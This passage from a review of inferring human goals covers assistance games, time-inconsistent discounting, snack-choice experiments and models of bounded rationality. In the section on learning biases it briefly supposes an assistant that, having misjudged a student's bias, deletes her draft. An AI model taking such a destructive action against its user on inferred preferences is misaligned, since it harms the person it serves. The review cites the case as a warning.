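Part of the explanation is that people taught in different ways. Of the participants who had a reason to teach, only 70 per cent fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of ordinary behaviour. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed. That drop doesn't fully explain the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The participants must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers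 had not identified.

A mixture of the two models predicted the participants' behaviour much better than either did alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at guessing the reward. Milli and Dragan showed that better prediction can even make inference worse. Suppose that only dieters ever weigh their food. A model that underestimates how often they do so will predict their behaviour badly, but it will still identify a dieter as soon as she weighs her food. When dieters and non-dieters both do something, such as eating cake, the inference depends on how much more often one group does it than the other. A model may get this ratio wrong and still predict most of what people do.

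Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found a related weakness in methods like Fisac and colleagues'. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, they describe a teacher and a learner who repeatedly adjust to each other's expectations until nothing changes. If the process runs to the end, small disagreements in their starting assumptions change the result only slightly. Methods that stop after one or two rounds, as Wang and colleagues say Fisac and colleagues' does, are often far from the best solution and much more sensitive to misjudging the other party.

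Running more rounds would not solve the dieter's problem, though, because the guarantee covers small differences between two people who are both trying to communicate, and she wasn't.

### Assistants that follow instructions

A pragmatic reading is easier to justify when a person speaks to the assistant, because an instruction is already a message. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that combines what people say with what they do. In one problem, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each.

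CLIPS assumes that the person has planned for both herself and the assistant, acts on that plan with Boltzmann errors, and sometimes puts part of it into words. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words if she had a given plan. The system then updates its probabilities for her goals and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. It doesn't treat its own past behaviour as evidence, because an assistant that had been standing still might then infer that she wants something she could do without help.

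Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems. On average, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the player's words and 0.31 when it used only her actions. The 100 human raters who saw the same kinds of puzzle averaged 0.67. When two red doors fitted an instruction, CLIPS could choose the one that led to both of the gems the player might want.

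These results show the value of combining words with actions, but CLIPS was helping a simulated person who planned sensibly towards one goal. CLIPS also checks every possible goal, which would take too long with many goals, and it can't ask questions. If a dieter said "no more cake, please" and then took a slice, the system would treat both as evidence of the same plan. It could explain a slice that she took against her plan only as random error.

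### From four recipes to Minecraft houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a far larger problem than earlier studies, which had used fewer than 20 goals. Its assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct change to the building earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

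A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero splits the problem between a neural network, which predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure, which uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

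The assistant also needed a model of the person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. One, which approximated Boltzmann rationality, completed 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, far more than the 42 per cent that real people completed. Assistants trained with this model, or with another that chose actions purely to maximise reward, performed worst when paired with the other models. The researchers chose a model that learned to imitate recordings of five people and then used some planning to improve on the imitation. It completed 44 per cent of a house in five minutes.

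Sixteen people then built houses with the resulting assistant. They needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned only by imitation. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it removed other blocks that were too high. It treated the correction as information about the whole wall, although nobody had programmed it with a theory of how people teach.

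This approach avoids some of the trouble Milli and Dragan found, because the model of the person comes partly from what people did. But every recording came with a blueprint of the house the person had been told to build, so the researchers knew which blocks were mistakes. To learn how dieters lapse in the same way, the researchers would need recordings of people whose real goals they already knew.

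*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies one of these games, in which a robot must work out which of two Tetris shapes a person is building. It emphasises that the robot can't interpret a block from its position alone. An upward placement is informative only if the person would have been less likely to make it when building the other shape, so the robot's conclusion depends on her whole policy.

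*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to conversations with language-model assistants that can ask clarifying questions. The assistant plans with a fixed model of the user, and the experiments deliberately test it on a simulated user who differs from that model. This test is more realistic than ChefWorld's, where the human behaved exactly as the robot expected, but a simulated user may still not make the mistakes that people make.

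A clarifying question could help the dieter's robot, but her answer may depend on when it asks. She may sincerely say at breakfast that she wants to avoid cake, and at eight that evening that she wants a slice. In CIRL, however, θ is set at the start and stays fixed, as the Minecraft players' blueprints did while they built.

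## Preferences that reverse as time passes

The dieter can answer differently at breakfast and in the evening even if her reward function stays fixed, because the time until each reward changes. At breakfast, the pleasure of the cake is hours away and the benefits of the diet are months away. By evening, the pleasure is seconds away, while the benefits are still months away.

### Discount functions

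A discount function, d(t), is the weight that a person now gives to a reward t steps in the future. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and later rewards usually have less. The value of a plan is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by its weight. Three forms are common:

- Exponential: d(t) = γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1
- Hyperbolic: d(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting
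- Quasi-hyperbolic: d(0) = 1, and d(t) = b × δ^t for every later step, where b and δ are between 0 and 1

Under exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's remaining value by the same fraction, such as 10 per cent if γ is 0.9. Under hyperbolic discounting, the fraction shrinks as the wait gets longer. If k is 1, the first day halves the value, but the hundredth takes away only about 1 per cent of what is left.

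The quasi-hyperbolic form reduces the value of all future rewards by a fixed share because they are not immediate, then discounts them at a constant rate as the delay grows. Phelps and Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied it to a single person's conflicts with herself, because it behaves much like a hyperbola and is easier to work with. Economists usually write b as β, which is unrelated to the β of Boltzmann rationality. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a review of the field, reports typical estimates of b well below 1 and of δ close to 1.

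These functions apply to pleasures and pains, not to payments. Even a very impatient person with savings may not care whether her salary arrives on Friday or Monday, because she can spend the same amount over the weekend either way. Choices about food or exercise are therefore better evidence of how people discount than choices about cash.

### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Time inconsistency means preferring one plan in advance and another when the time comes to act, despite learning nothing new. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) proved that a person who discounts rewards according to their delay will always keep to her plans only if she discounts exponentially.

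Suppose a man decides in 1956 how to divide his savings between 1957 and 1958. His decision depends on the relative weight of the two years, d(2) ÷ d(1). When 1957 arrives, their relative weight is d(1) ÷ d(0), and he will keep to his plan only if this ratio equals the earlier one. If he is always to keep to his plans, the ratio must be the same for every pair of neighbouring years, so each weight must be the same fraction, γ, of the one before. Since d(0) is 1, d(t) = γ^t.

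The proof doesn't cover weights attached to calendar dates. Strotz gives the example of looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is his birthday, it matters as much in March as in August, and he has no reason to change his mind as it approaches. But he may well change his mind if the date matters more because it is getting closer.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a typical reversal. A person prefers a smaller reward today to a larger one tomorrow, but if both are a year further away, she is more willing to wait the extra day. Suppose the rewards are worth 10 and 15 to her, and she discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by 1 plus the delay in days (k = 1). Today she compares 10 with 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 and takes the smaller reward. If the rewards are 365 and 366 days away, she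 compares 10 ÷ 366 = 0.027 with 15 ÷ 367 = 0.041 and plans to wait for the larger one, but when the year is up she will take the smaller one instead.

An exponential discounter with γ at 0.6 also takes the smaller reward today, since 15 × 0.6 is 9. She is very impatient, but she is consistent, and makes the same choice a year ahead because the added delay shrinks both values by the same proportion.

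### One reward function, three behaviours

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates preference reversal with the example of a gym. A woman can buy a membership, which is worth −1 to her, or go home, which is worth 0. If she buys it, she can then exercise, which is worth −16 because of the effort, or go home. If she exercises, she becomes fit, which is worth 30. She multiplies the value of anything t steps in the future by 1 ÷ (1 + t).

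Before she buys, the full plan is worth:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

This is better than going home. But once she has paid and is standing at the gym door, exercising is worth:

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

Now going home is better. The effort has moved from one step away to the present, which doubles its weight from 1/2 to 1, while the weight of the benefit has risen only from 1/3 to 1/2. Her reward function has not changed, and she has learned nothing new about the gym.

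What she does depends on how she deals with the reversal. A resolute agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent also buys it, because she assumes she will follow through, but at the door she changes her mind and goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would also go home and waste the fee, so she never buys the membership.

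| Agent | Buys a membership | Exercises | Value of the outcome, judged from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Naive | Yes | No | −1 |
| Sophisticated | No | No | 0 |

All three agents have the same reward and discount functions. Yet an observer could easily conclude that the sophisticated agent has no interest in fitness and that the naive one likes owning gym memberships.

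Exponential discounting would remove these differences. With the same rewards, buying the membership is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.59, and exercising once at the door is worthwhile whenever γ is above about 0.53, so anyone who would buy would also exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the three kinds of agent coincide under exponential discounting. They also note that most work on IRL assumes exponential discounting, although extensive behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

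At the door, the naive agent values going home 1 more than exercising. If we add Boltzmann errors to her choices, a higher β means fewer errors and makes her more likely to abandon her plan. Her lapse therefore doesn't look like noise.

People can also be partly naive, expecting to be tempted but underestimating how much. Suppose a woman discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with b at 0.5 and δ at 1, and is considering a gym membership. A visit takes 16 units of effort and brings a later benefit of 30. If she believes that her b will be 0.55, she expects to value the benefit at 16.5 when she gets to the gym, which is enough to make her exercise, so she buys the membership. At the door she values the benefit at only 0.5 × 30 = 15, so she goes home. Although she underestimates her temptation only slightly, she makes the same choices as someone who expects no temptation at all.

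A sophisticated agent may also be able to commit herself in advance. Suppose she can promise a friend a payment that would cost her 2 if she skips the gym. At the door, going home would then be worth −2 and exercising −1, so she exercises. Judged from the start, the arrangement is worth 1 to her. Strotz called this precommitment, and distinguished it from "consistent planning", in which a person chooses the best plan among those she will actually follow. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

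Strotz thought that uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities kept people from precommitting more often. Ericson and Laibson still consider it an open question why pure commitment is rare in markets. Someone who refuses to commit may be naive about temptation or may want to keep her options open.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested for reversals with free snacks. They asked employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam which snack they would like in a week. The choices were apples, bananas, crisps, nuts, and Mars and Snickers bars. A week later the researchers came back and offered the full choice again, without mentioning the earlier answer. When people asked what they had chosen, the researchers claimed not to know.

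Each of the 200 participants made both choices either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. This produced four groups of 50:

| Time of advance choice | Time of immediate choice | Chose fruit in advance | Switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack | Switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon | Late afternoon | 22% | 82% | 5% |
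| After lunch | Late afternoon | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Late afternoon | After lunch | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| After lunch | After lunch | 74% | 62% | 8% |

*The percentages in the last two columns are shares of those who had first chosen that kind of snack.*

About half of all participants chose fruit in advance. The switching rates imply that only about one in six took it on the day.

In the group that made both choices after lunch, the share choosing fruit fell from 74 to about 30 per cent. High switching rates alone would be weak evidence of a change in preferences, because people who choose partly at random also switch often. But if their tastes were stable, those switches would leave the share choosing fruit roughly unchanged.

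Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can produce this pattern. In Read and van Leeuwen's illustration, a healthy snack is worth 25 when a person eats it and 200 later, while an unhealthy one is worth 100 both times. Suppose b is 0.5 and δ is 1. If she is about to eat, she prefers the unhealthy snack, which is worth 100 + 50 = 150, to the healthy one, which is worth 25 + 100 = 125. If both values are still at least one step away, b halves all of them, so she prefers the healthy snack by 112.5 to 100.

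The advance choice always came first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of immediacy from the effect of being asked a second time. Many participants felt that they should take the snack they had originally chosen, and the researchers reminded them that they could have any snack. This reminder may have encouraged some to switch. Still, the shift was large and appeared in all four groups.

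The results also suggest that people's choices do not always reflect their long-term interests, even when they choose in advance. Among those who would receive their snack after lunch, 74 per cent chose fruit when asked after lunch, but only 56 per cent did when asked late in the afternoon. Their hunger when asked affected their choice of a snack they would eat a week later, when they would probably not be hungry. An assistant that took the dieter's weekly shopping order just before dinner might get a less healthy list than one that asked her just afterwards.

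### Other explanations for reversals

A person may discount the future steeply at first because she doubts that a promised reward will arrive. Suppose she thinks an offer is equally likely to be safe or to have a 50 per cent chance of disappearing each day. A reward due tomorrow then has a 75 per cent chance of surviving, one due in two days about 63 per cent, and one due in three days about 56 per cent. Each further day adds less risk, so her discount rate falls with delay, as it does in hyperbolic discounting. Schultheis and colleagues show that a constant but unknown risk produces an exactly hyperbolic discount curve if her beliefs about the risk follow a particular distribution.

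With these beliefs, she would take a reward of 10 today over one of 13 tomorrow, since 13 × 0.75 is 9.75. If the two rewards were two and three days away, she would plan to wait for the larger one. If the offer still stands after those two days, she is 80 per cent sure that it is safe. A reward of 13 tomorrow is then worth 13 × 0.9 = 11.7, so she keeps to her plan. Her choices on the first day look hyperbolic, but she never reverses. Ericson and Laibson make the same point about this kind of model, though they note that uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can produce reversals. Doubts about delivery are also a poor explanation for the Amsterdam results, because the same researchers brought the fruit and the chocolate at the same time.

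Changing tastes may also explain the reversals. Someone who plans to run on Saturday and then twists her ankle hasn't been inconsistent, because she never preferred to run with a twisted ankle. Similarly, a person might want fruit next week unless she turns out to be very hungry. This may explain some of the switching among people who chose after lunch and received their snack late in the afternoon. It is less convincing for the two groups who made both choices at the same time of day, since they should have been about equally hungry each time. However, Read and van Leeuwen used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger rather than measuring each person's appetite.

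Misjudging time could have a similar effect. Suppose the gap between today and tomorrow feels longer to someone than the gap between day 365 and day 366. If she discounts exponentially according to how long a wait feels, she will seem to discount hyperbolically when the wait is measured in calendar days. Ericson and Laibson compare this to an optical illusion. Once she notices the error, she has reason to correct her estimate of the wait, but no obvious reason to restrict her own choices.

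*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) poses a more fundamental challenge. In its model, people care about which options are available as well as which one they choose, because resisting temptation makes them worse off. Suppose that exercising is worth 4 to a woman, napping is worth 0, and resisting a nap takes away 1. With a sofa in the room, she would still exercise, but exercising would be worth only 3 to her. She would therefore give up as much as 1 to have the sofa removed, although she would never have used it. If resisting took away 6, exercising with the sofa there would be worth −2, so she would nap.

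A woman may choose exercise for next week and a nap for today, as someone with hyperbolic preferences would, and still have consistent preferences. She always most prefers to exercise with no sofa nearby, and what she does depends on whether she has to face the temptation. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) argue that a model with preferences like hers can explain the reversals that led economists to time-inconsistent preferences, while also allowing people to exert self-control.

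Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased" for all these patterns, because "bias" implies that a person is making a mistake. They also point out that paying to remove an option could help to separate two of the explanations. A present-biased person will pay to remove an option only if this changes what she does, whereas someone who finds temptation itself unpleasant may pay to remove an option she would have resisted. If the dieter always leaves the cake in the fridge untouched but still asks her assistant to stop buying it, present bias alone doesn't explain her request.

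## Inferring goals, beliefs and biases together

Skalse and Abate's three gym-goers had identical rewards but behaved differently because they planned differently. An observer who sees that a woman bought a membership and never exercised has to work out both what she wants and how she plans. Evans and colleagues built a system that infers the two together.

### A posterior over whole people

The system describes a person as a bundle of five parts:

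- Utilities: how much she values each outcome
- Beliefs: the probabilities she gives to facts she can't see, such as whether a shop is open
- Discount rate: the number k in the hyperbolic weight 1 ÷ (1 + k × delay)
- Noise: how often she departs from the best option, set by the β of the Boltzmann rule
- Type: no discounting, naive or sophisticated

Each combination of goals, beliefs and biases predicts how likely the person is to take each path, so the system can apply Bayes' rule to these combinations just as it does to goals alone. To find the probability that she prefers one restaurant to another, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which she values the first more.

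Calculating how likely a path is under each bundle is the hard part, because a planner's next move depends on what she expects to do later. The program therefore has to simulate how she predicts her own later choices. A naive planner expects her later self to still weight rewards by their distance from today, while a sophisticated planner expects her later self to weight them by their distance from the later moment.

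Evans and colleagues started by treating every value in a fixed range as equally likely. They considered only a limited set of values for each part so that the program could check every combination. Ten values for each of six numbers, along with three types, would give three million combinations. A computer can handle that many for a small map, but each new number multiplies the total by ten.

### Alice and Beth go to lunch

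Alice set out for the vegetarian café and ended up with a doughnut, even though another branch of the same doughnut shop was closer to her starting point. Her path was an inefficient way to get either meal. She would have gone to the closer branch if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and she would have reached the café if she had wanted to eat there and felt no temptation.

Temptation can explain the path. In the model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be attractive at the door and disappointing afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −4 a step later, while the café is worth 4 and then 13. The café is better overall, by 17 to 6. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is three steps away, the one on Alice's route is four and the café is six. If k is 1, her options have these values:

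| Option | At the start | One step from the doughnut shop on her route |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 1.70 | – |
| Doughnut shop on her route | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| Café | 2.20 | 3.60 |

A naive Alice sets out for the café but changes her mind near the doughnut shop. If the café's later reward had been 8 instead of 13, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop. If it had been 14, she would have resisted the doughnut and gone on to the café. Her path therefore suggests that she values the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist. The system of Evans and colleagues reaches the same conclusion from her path, but offers one alternative explanation, that her choices are very noisy.

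Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would give in on Alice's route, so she takes a longer one that avoids the doughnut shop. With the figures above and a detour of eight steps, the café is worth 1.74 to her at the start, slightly more than the nearer doughnut shop. An observer who ignored time inconsistency would think her route was needlessly long.

If Beth walks towards the closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. If she was sure the shop was open, her path is evidence that she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her path doesn't show whether she likes them. The joint posterior gives a probability for each combination of tastes and beliefs. Separate estimates would lose the connection between the two, so learning what she believed could no longer inform the estimate of what she wanted.

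Her discount rate and her liking for the café are linked in a similar way. If she didn't much like the café, she would have gone for a doughnut. If she liked it very much and discounted only mildly, she could have walked past the doughnut shop without giving in. The detour makes most sense when her liking for the café and her discounting are roughly in balance.

### Two doughnuts and one vegetarian lunch

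Evans and colleagues then gave the system three lunches by the same person. She ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, on a day when she took Beth's detour. The system assigned a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the café lunch as noise.

Counting meals can mislead because it ignores the route. Someone who loves doughnuts has little reason to walk the long way round to a café, but someone who prefers the café and is easily tempted has good reason to. Suppose a tempted café-lover would eat a doughnut on each of the two other days with probability 0.5 and take the detour with probability 0.4, while the figures for a doughnut-lover are 0.9 and 0.05. The three lunches then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 for the café-lover and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04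 for the doughnut-lover. If the two were equally likely at first, the probabilities are now about 71 per cent for the café-lover and 29 per cent for the doughnut-lover.

These figures are also invented, and the answer depends heavily on how much noise the observer allows. If doughnut-lovers take a detour by chance with probability 0.15, the probability that she prefers the café falls to 45 per cent. Likewise, the real system's probability for the café rose above 0.59 when Evans and colleagues assumed from the start that high noise was less likely.

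### What the human judges thought

To check whether such inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues compared them with people's. In their first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen two lunches that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice, and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth. Explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk scored lower.

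The list included temptation, so the participants did not have to think of it themselves. In the second experiment, participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. This time they saw no earlier lunches and were not told that the walker knew the facts. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or she might have liked the other one better.

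The system and the participants gave the same three leading explanations for each path. The system also ranked temptation below false beliefs and preferences, because temptation explains these paths only if the café's value lies in a narrow range. If Alice did not know about the nearer shop, her path would make sense under many values.

In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three lunches and said which restaurant the person preferred, and 27 of them (54 per cent) chose the café. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval of ±7 percentage points, but for 50 single answers that is about one standard error. A 95 per cent interval would be about ±14 points, which includes an even split, so the result doesn't show that most people would agree with the system's inference. It is still some evidence against the idea that people simply count meals, since nearly everyone would then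 have chosen the doughnut shop.

The closeness of 54 per cent to 0.59 is also not very meaningful, because if every judge had been 59 per cent sure of the café, all 50 would have chosen it.

The three experiments also can't check their answers against real preferences, because Alice and Beth are figures on a small grid. They test whether the system's conclusions resemble human opinion, which may be wrong about other people's motives. Evans and colleagues name more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgment as priorities for later work. Their model also assumes that a person's policy stays the same over time, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, so it doesn't fit someone who learns after a few bad lunches to avoid the doughnut shop.

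### Failing for lack of foresight

Unlike Alice, whose preferences reverse on the way to lunch, some people want the same thing throughout and fail because they didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of failure with a maze containing three coloured gems, several locked doors and some keys that each open only one door. A player who wants the blue gem picks up a key and opens the first door on the way to it, then finds a second locked door. She should have collected two other keys first, and now she can't get to them.

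A standard Boltzmann model has trouble inferring this player's goal because it assumes that she has worked out the consequences of every action and errs only when she acts. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the blue gem would hardly ever use her key in a way that puts the gem permanently out of reach. An observer using this model therefore concludes that she probably wanted something else.

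Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model a person who plans a little, acts, and plans again. Each time she plans, she considers a limited number of future situations. The limit varies at random and is rarely very low or very high. She tends to explore the situations that look easiest to reach and closest to her goal. She then carries out the partial plan she has found, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. If her estimate of the distance to her goal ignores locked doors, opening the first door will look like progress to her.

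The observer's method uses this by keeping a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, and extending a plan only when the player has gone beyond it. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predict her moves and less to the others. For the player who wants the blue gem, the method cannot yet identify her goal when she picks up the first key. It rules out the red gem when she walks past its door, and identifies the blue gem as her goal when she opens the first door towards it. Although she fails to get the gem, the way she fails shows that she wanted it.

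In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The method's estimates correlated at 0.89 with their average judgments, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on paths by five real players, comparing its estimates with the players' true goals. Three-quarters of the way through a path, it ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze, which had three possible goals, and 73 per cent of the time in a word-building game, which had five. Five players is a very small sample, but comparing estimates with true goals is a more direct test than comparing them with observers' judgments.

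On simulated gem-maze paths, a version of the Boltzmann model that had the observed paths in advance ranked the right goal first 80 per cent of the time at the three-quarter point, compared with 74 per cent for the new method. However, it gave the true goal a lower typical probability, 0.42 compared with 0.61. An assistant watching someone live would not have the paths in advance, and without them the Boltzmann model did no better than chance.

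### Separating kinds of mistake

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to three kinds of mistake. People can plan badly, as in the maze, carry out a good plan clumsily, or briefly confuse their goal with a similar one. In the word-building game, a player who wants to spell "pear" might stack the letters as "paer". A Boltzmann observer then favours "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from there. Human judges recognised the misspelling and stayed with "pear", which the extended model also favoured.

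Across 16 paths in each game, the extended model's estimates correlated with people's average judgments at 0.87 in one game (18 people) and 0.86 in the other (27 people). In the maze, the judges identified the gem a player wanted as soon as she opened the wrong door, though they knew she could no longer get it. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards a different gem, the only one she could still reach without a key.

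The Boltzmann model, which treats mistakes as random noise, explained small mistakes well enough. It did slightly better than the extended model when players took a few false steps in the maze, and it also did well on planning errors in the word game that took only one or two moves to undo. Noise becomes a poor explanation when a mistake goes on for longer. A man who turns back for his umbrella just outside his door might have made a slip, but if he turns back at the bus stop, he more likely forgot it.

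The judges could allow for mistakes without being able to name them. When asked afterwards whether a mistake had occurred, they noticed 81 per cent of mistakes in the maze and 70 per cent in the word game, but they correctly identified clumsy actions in the word game only 20 per cent of the time. An assistant would therefore learn less by asking people to explain each other's mistakes than by asking them what the other person was trying to do.

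Researchers can also infer the limit on a person's planning. Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimated each person's goal together with how much computation the person puts into a decision. The method matched or beat Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant, and predicting human chess moves. The estimated budgets also correlated with measures such as players' skill, which suggests that they capture something real.

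### Learning the bias from data

All these methods need a researcher to decide in advance which mistakes people make, and a wrong choice can do harm. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An assistant that blamed hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

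An alternative is to learn people's biases from data. One difficulty is that the word "bias" covers very different kinds of mathematical objects, as the Alignment Forum post *What are biases anyway* argues. A false belief changes a person's picture of the world, present bias changes how she weights rewards, and a slip changes only her action. A system that learns biases must be flexible enough to represent all of these.

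Shah and colleagues used a neural network to stand in for the person's planner. Given a maze and a set of rewards, the network predicts what the person will do. They first trained it on 7,000 mazes where the rewards were known, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in another 1,000. The behaviour came from 12 kinds of simulated person, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The score was how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards:

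| Simulated person | Network trained to assume perfect choices | Network trained to assume Boltzmann noise | Network that learned the bias | Exact planner that ignores bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, no noise | 86% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
| Naive, with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximates planning, which reduces the reward it recovers. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, the network recovered about 87 per cent of the reward, compared with 98 per cent for an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

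The full results are more mixed. Without noise, the exact planner did better for all six kinds of person than the network that had learned the bias, even though the planner ignored the biases that five of the six had. With noise, the planner did worse in five of the six cases, and twice recovered only 9 per cent of the reward. A crude but exact model can therefore do well if people's errors are mild but fail badly if those errors are erratic.

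Learning the bias also required knowing the rewards in seven-eighths of the mazes, and such information is rarely available in real life. A second method needed no known rewards. It started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly, then adjusted that assumption, and it recovered 86 per cent on average. Without the starting assumption it recovered 3 per cent, because behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's biases from her goals.

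### How a bias can reveal a goal

Biases interfere less with inferring a person's goals when the observer knows what they are. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a biased person can even reveal more about her goals than a perfectly rational one.

Suppose a woman is walking to a restaurant that is worth 10 to her, and passes a doughnut shop on the way. She can stop at only one. An observer wants to know whether a doughnut is worth 4 to her or nothing, and thinks the two equally likely. If she is perfectly rational, she walks past the shop either way, and the observer learns nothing. If she considers only what is directly in front of her, she stops if she likes doughnuts and walks on if she doesn't. An observer who knows that she is short-sighted can therefore tell from a single walk whether she likes doughnuts.

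If the observer wrongly thinks she is rational, he will conclude from the same stop that she values a doughnut more than the restaurant. Her bias helps him infer her values only if he understands it. Even then, a bias may reveal only some of a person's values. Her stop, for example, doesn't show how much she values the restaurant, because she wasn't thinking about it.

Chan and colleagues found this effect in a driving simulation. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars, however much she cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if she cared a lot. An observer learned almost nothing from the far-sighted driver about which of four possible reward functions she had, but gained about half of the information needed to identify the short-sighted driver's reward function.

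Even random errors can help an observer infer how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Suppose one option is better by either 1 or 3. A perfect chooser takes it in both cases, so the observer cannot infer the size of the difference from her choices. A Boltzmann chooser errs more often when the difference is 1, so an observer who already knows β can infer the difference from how often she errs.

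Chan and colleagues simulated biases such as excessive optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control in small random problems with 64 possible reward functions. Given enough data, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses led, at some strength, to more accurate inference of the person's reward function than perfect rationality did, but often to less accurate inference at other strengths. An observer who assumed Boltzmann noise when the person had another bias could end up further from the truth than one who ignored the person's behaviour.

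These findings are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who measured how hard it is to discover a bias, because Chan and colleagues measured how useful a bias is once the observer has a good model of it. In many cases, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that used the Boltzmann assumption, and so did an observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. This favours a compromise in which researchers take a short list of likely biases from psychology and estimate their strength from the data, much as Evans and colleagues did for present bias.

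Both sets of people were simulated, though. Chan and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid, because researchers who asked real people to report their reward functions would have to assume that biases had not distorted the reports.

### Language models as observers

Most of these systems also need someone to list the possible goals in advance. Recent methods generate the list as they go. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes an observer of the word-building game that proposes "pink" as a goal when a player puts "i" on top of "n", then has to reconsider when she puts "t" on "p". Language models can suggest goals in less orderly settings because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people want.

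In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) combined a language model, GPT-4o, with Bayes' rule. GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes. At each step, it estimated how likely she would be to make each possible move under each hypothesis, given what she could see. A separate calculation then used these estimates to update the probability of each hypothesis.

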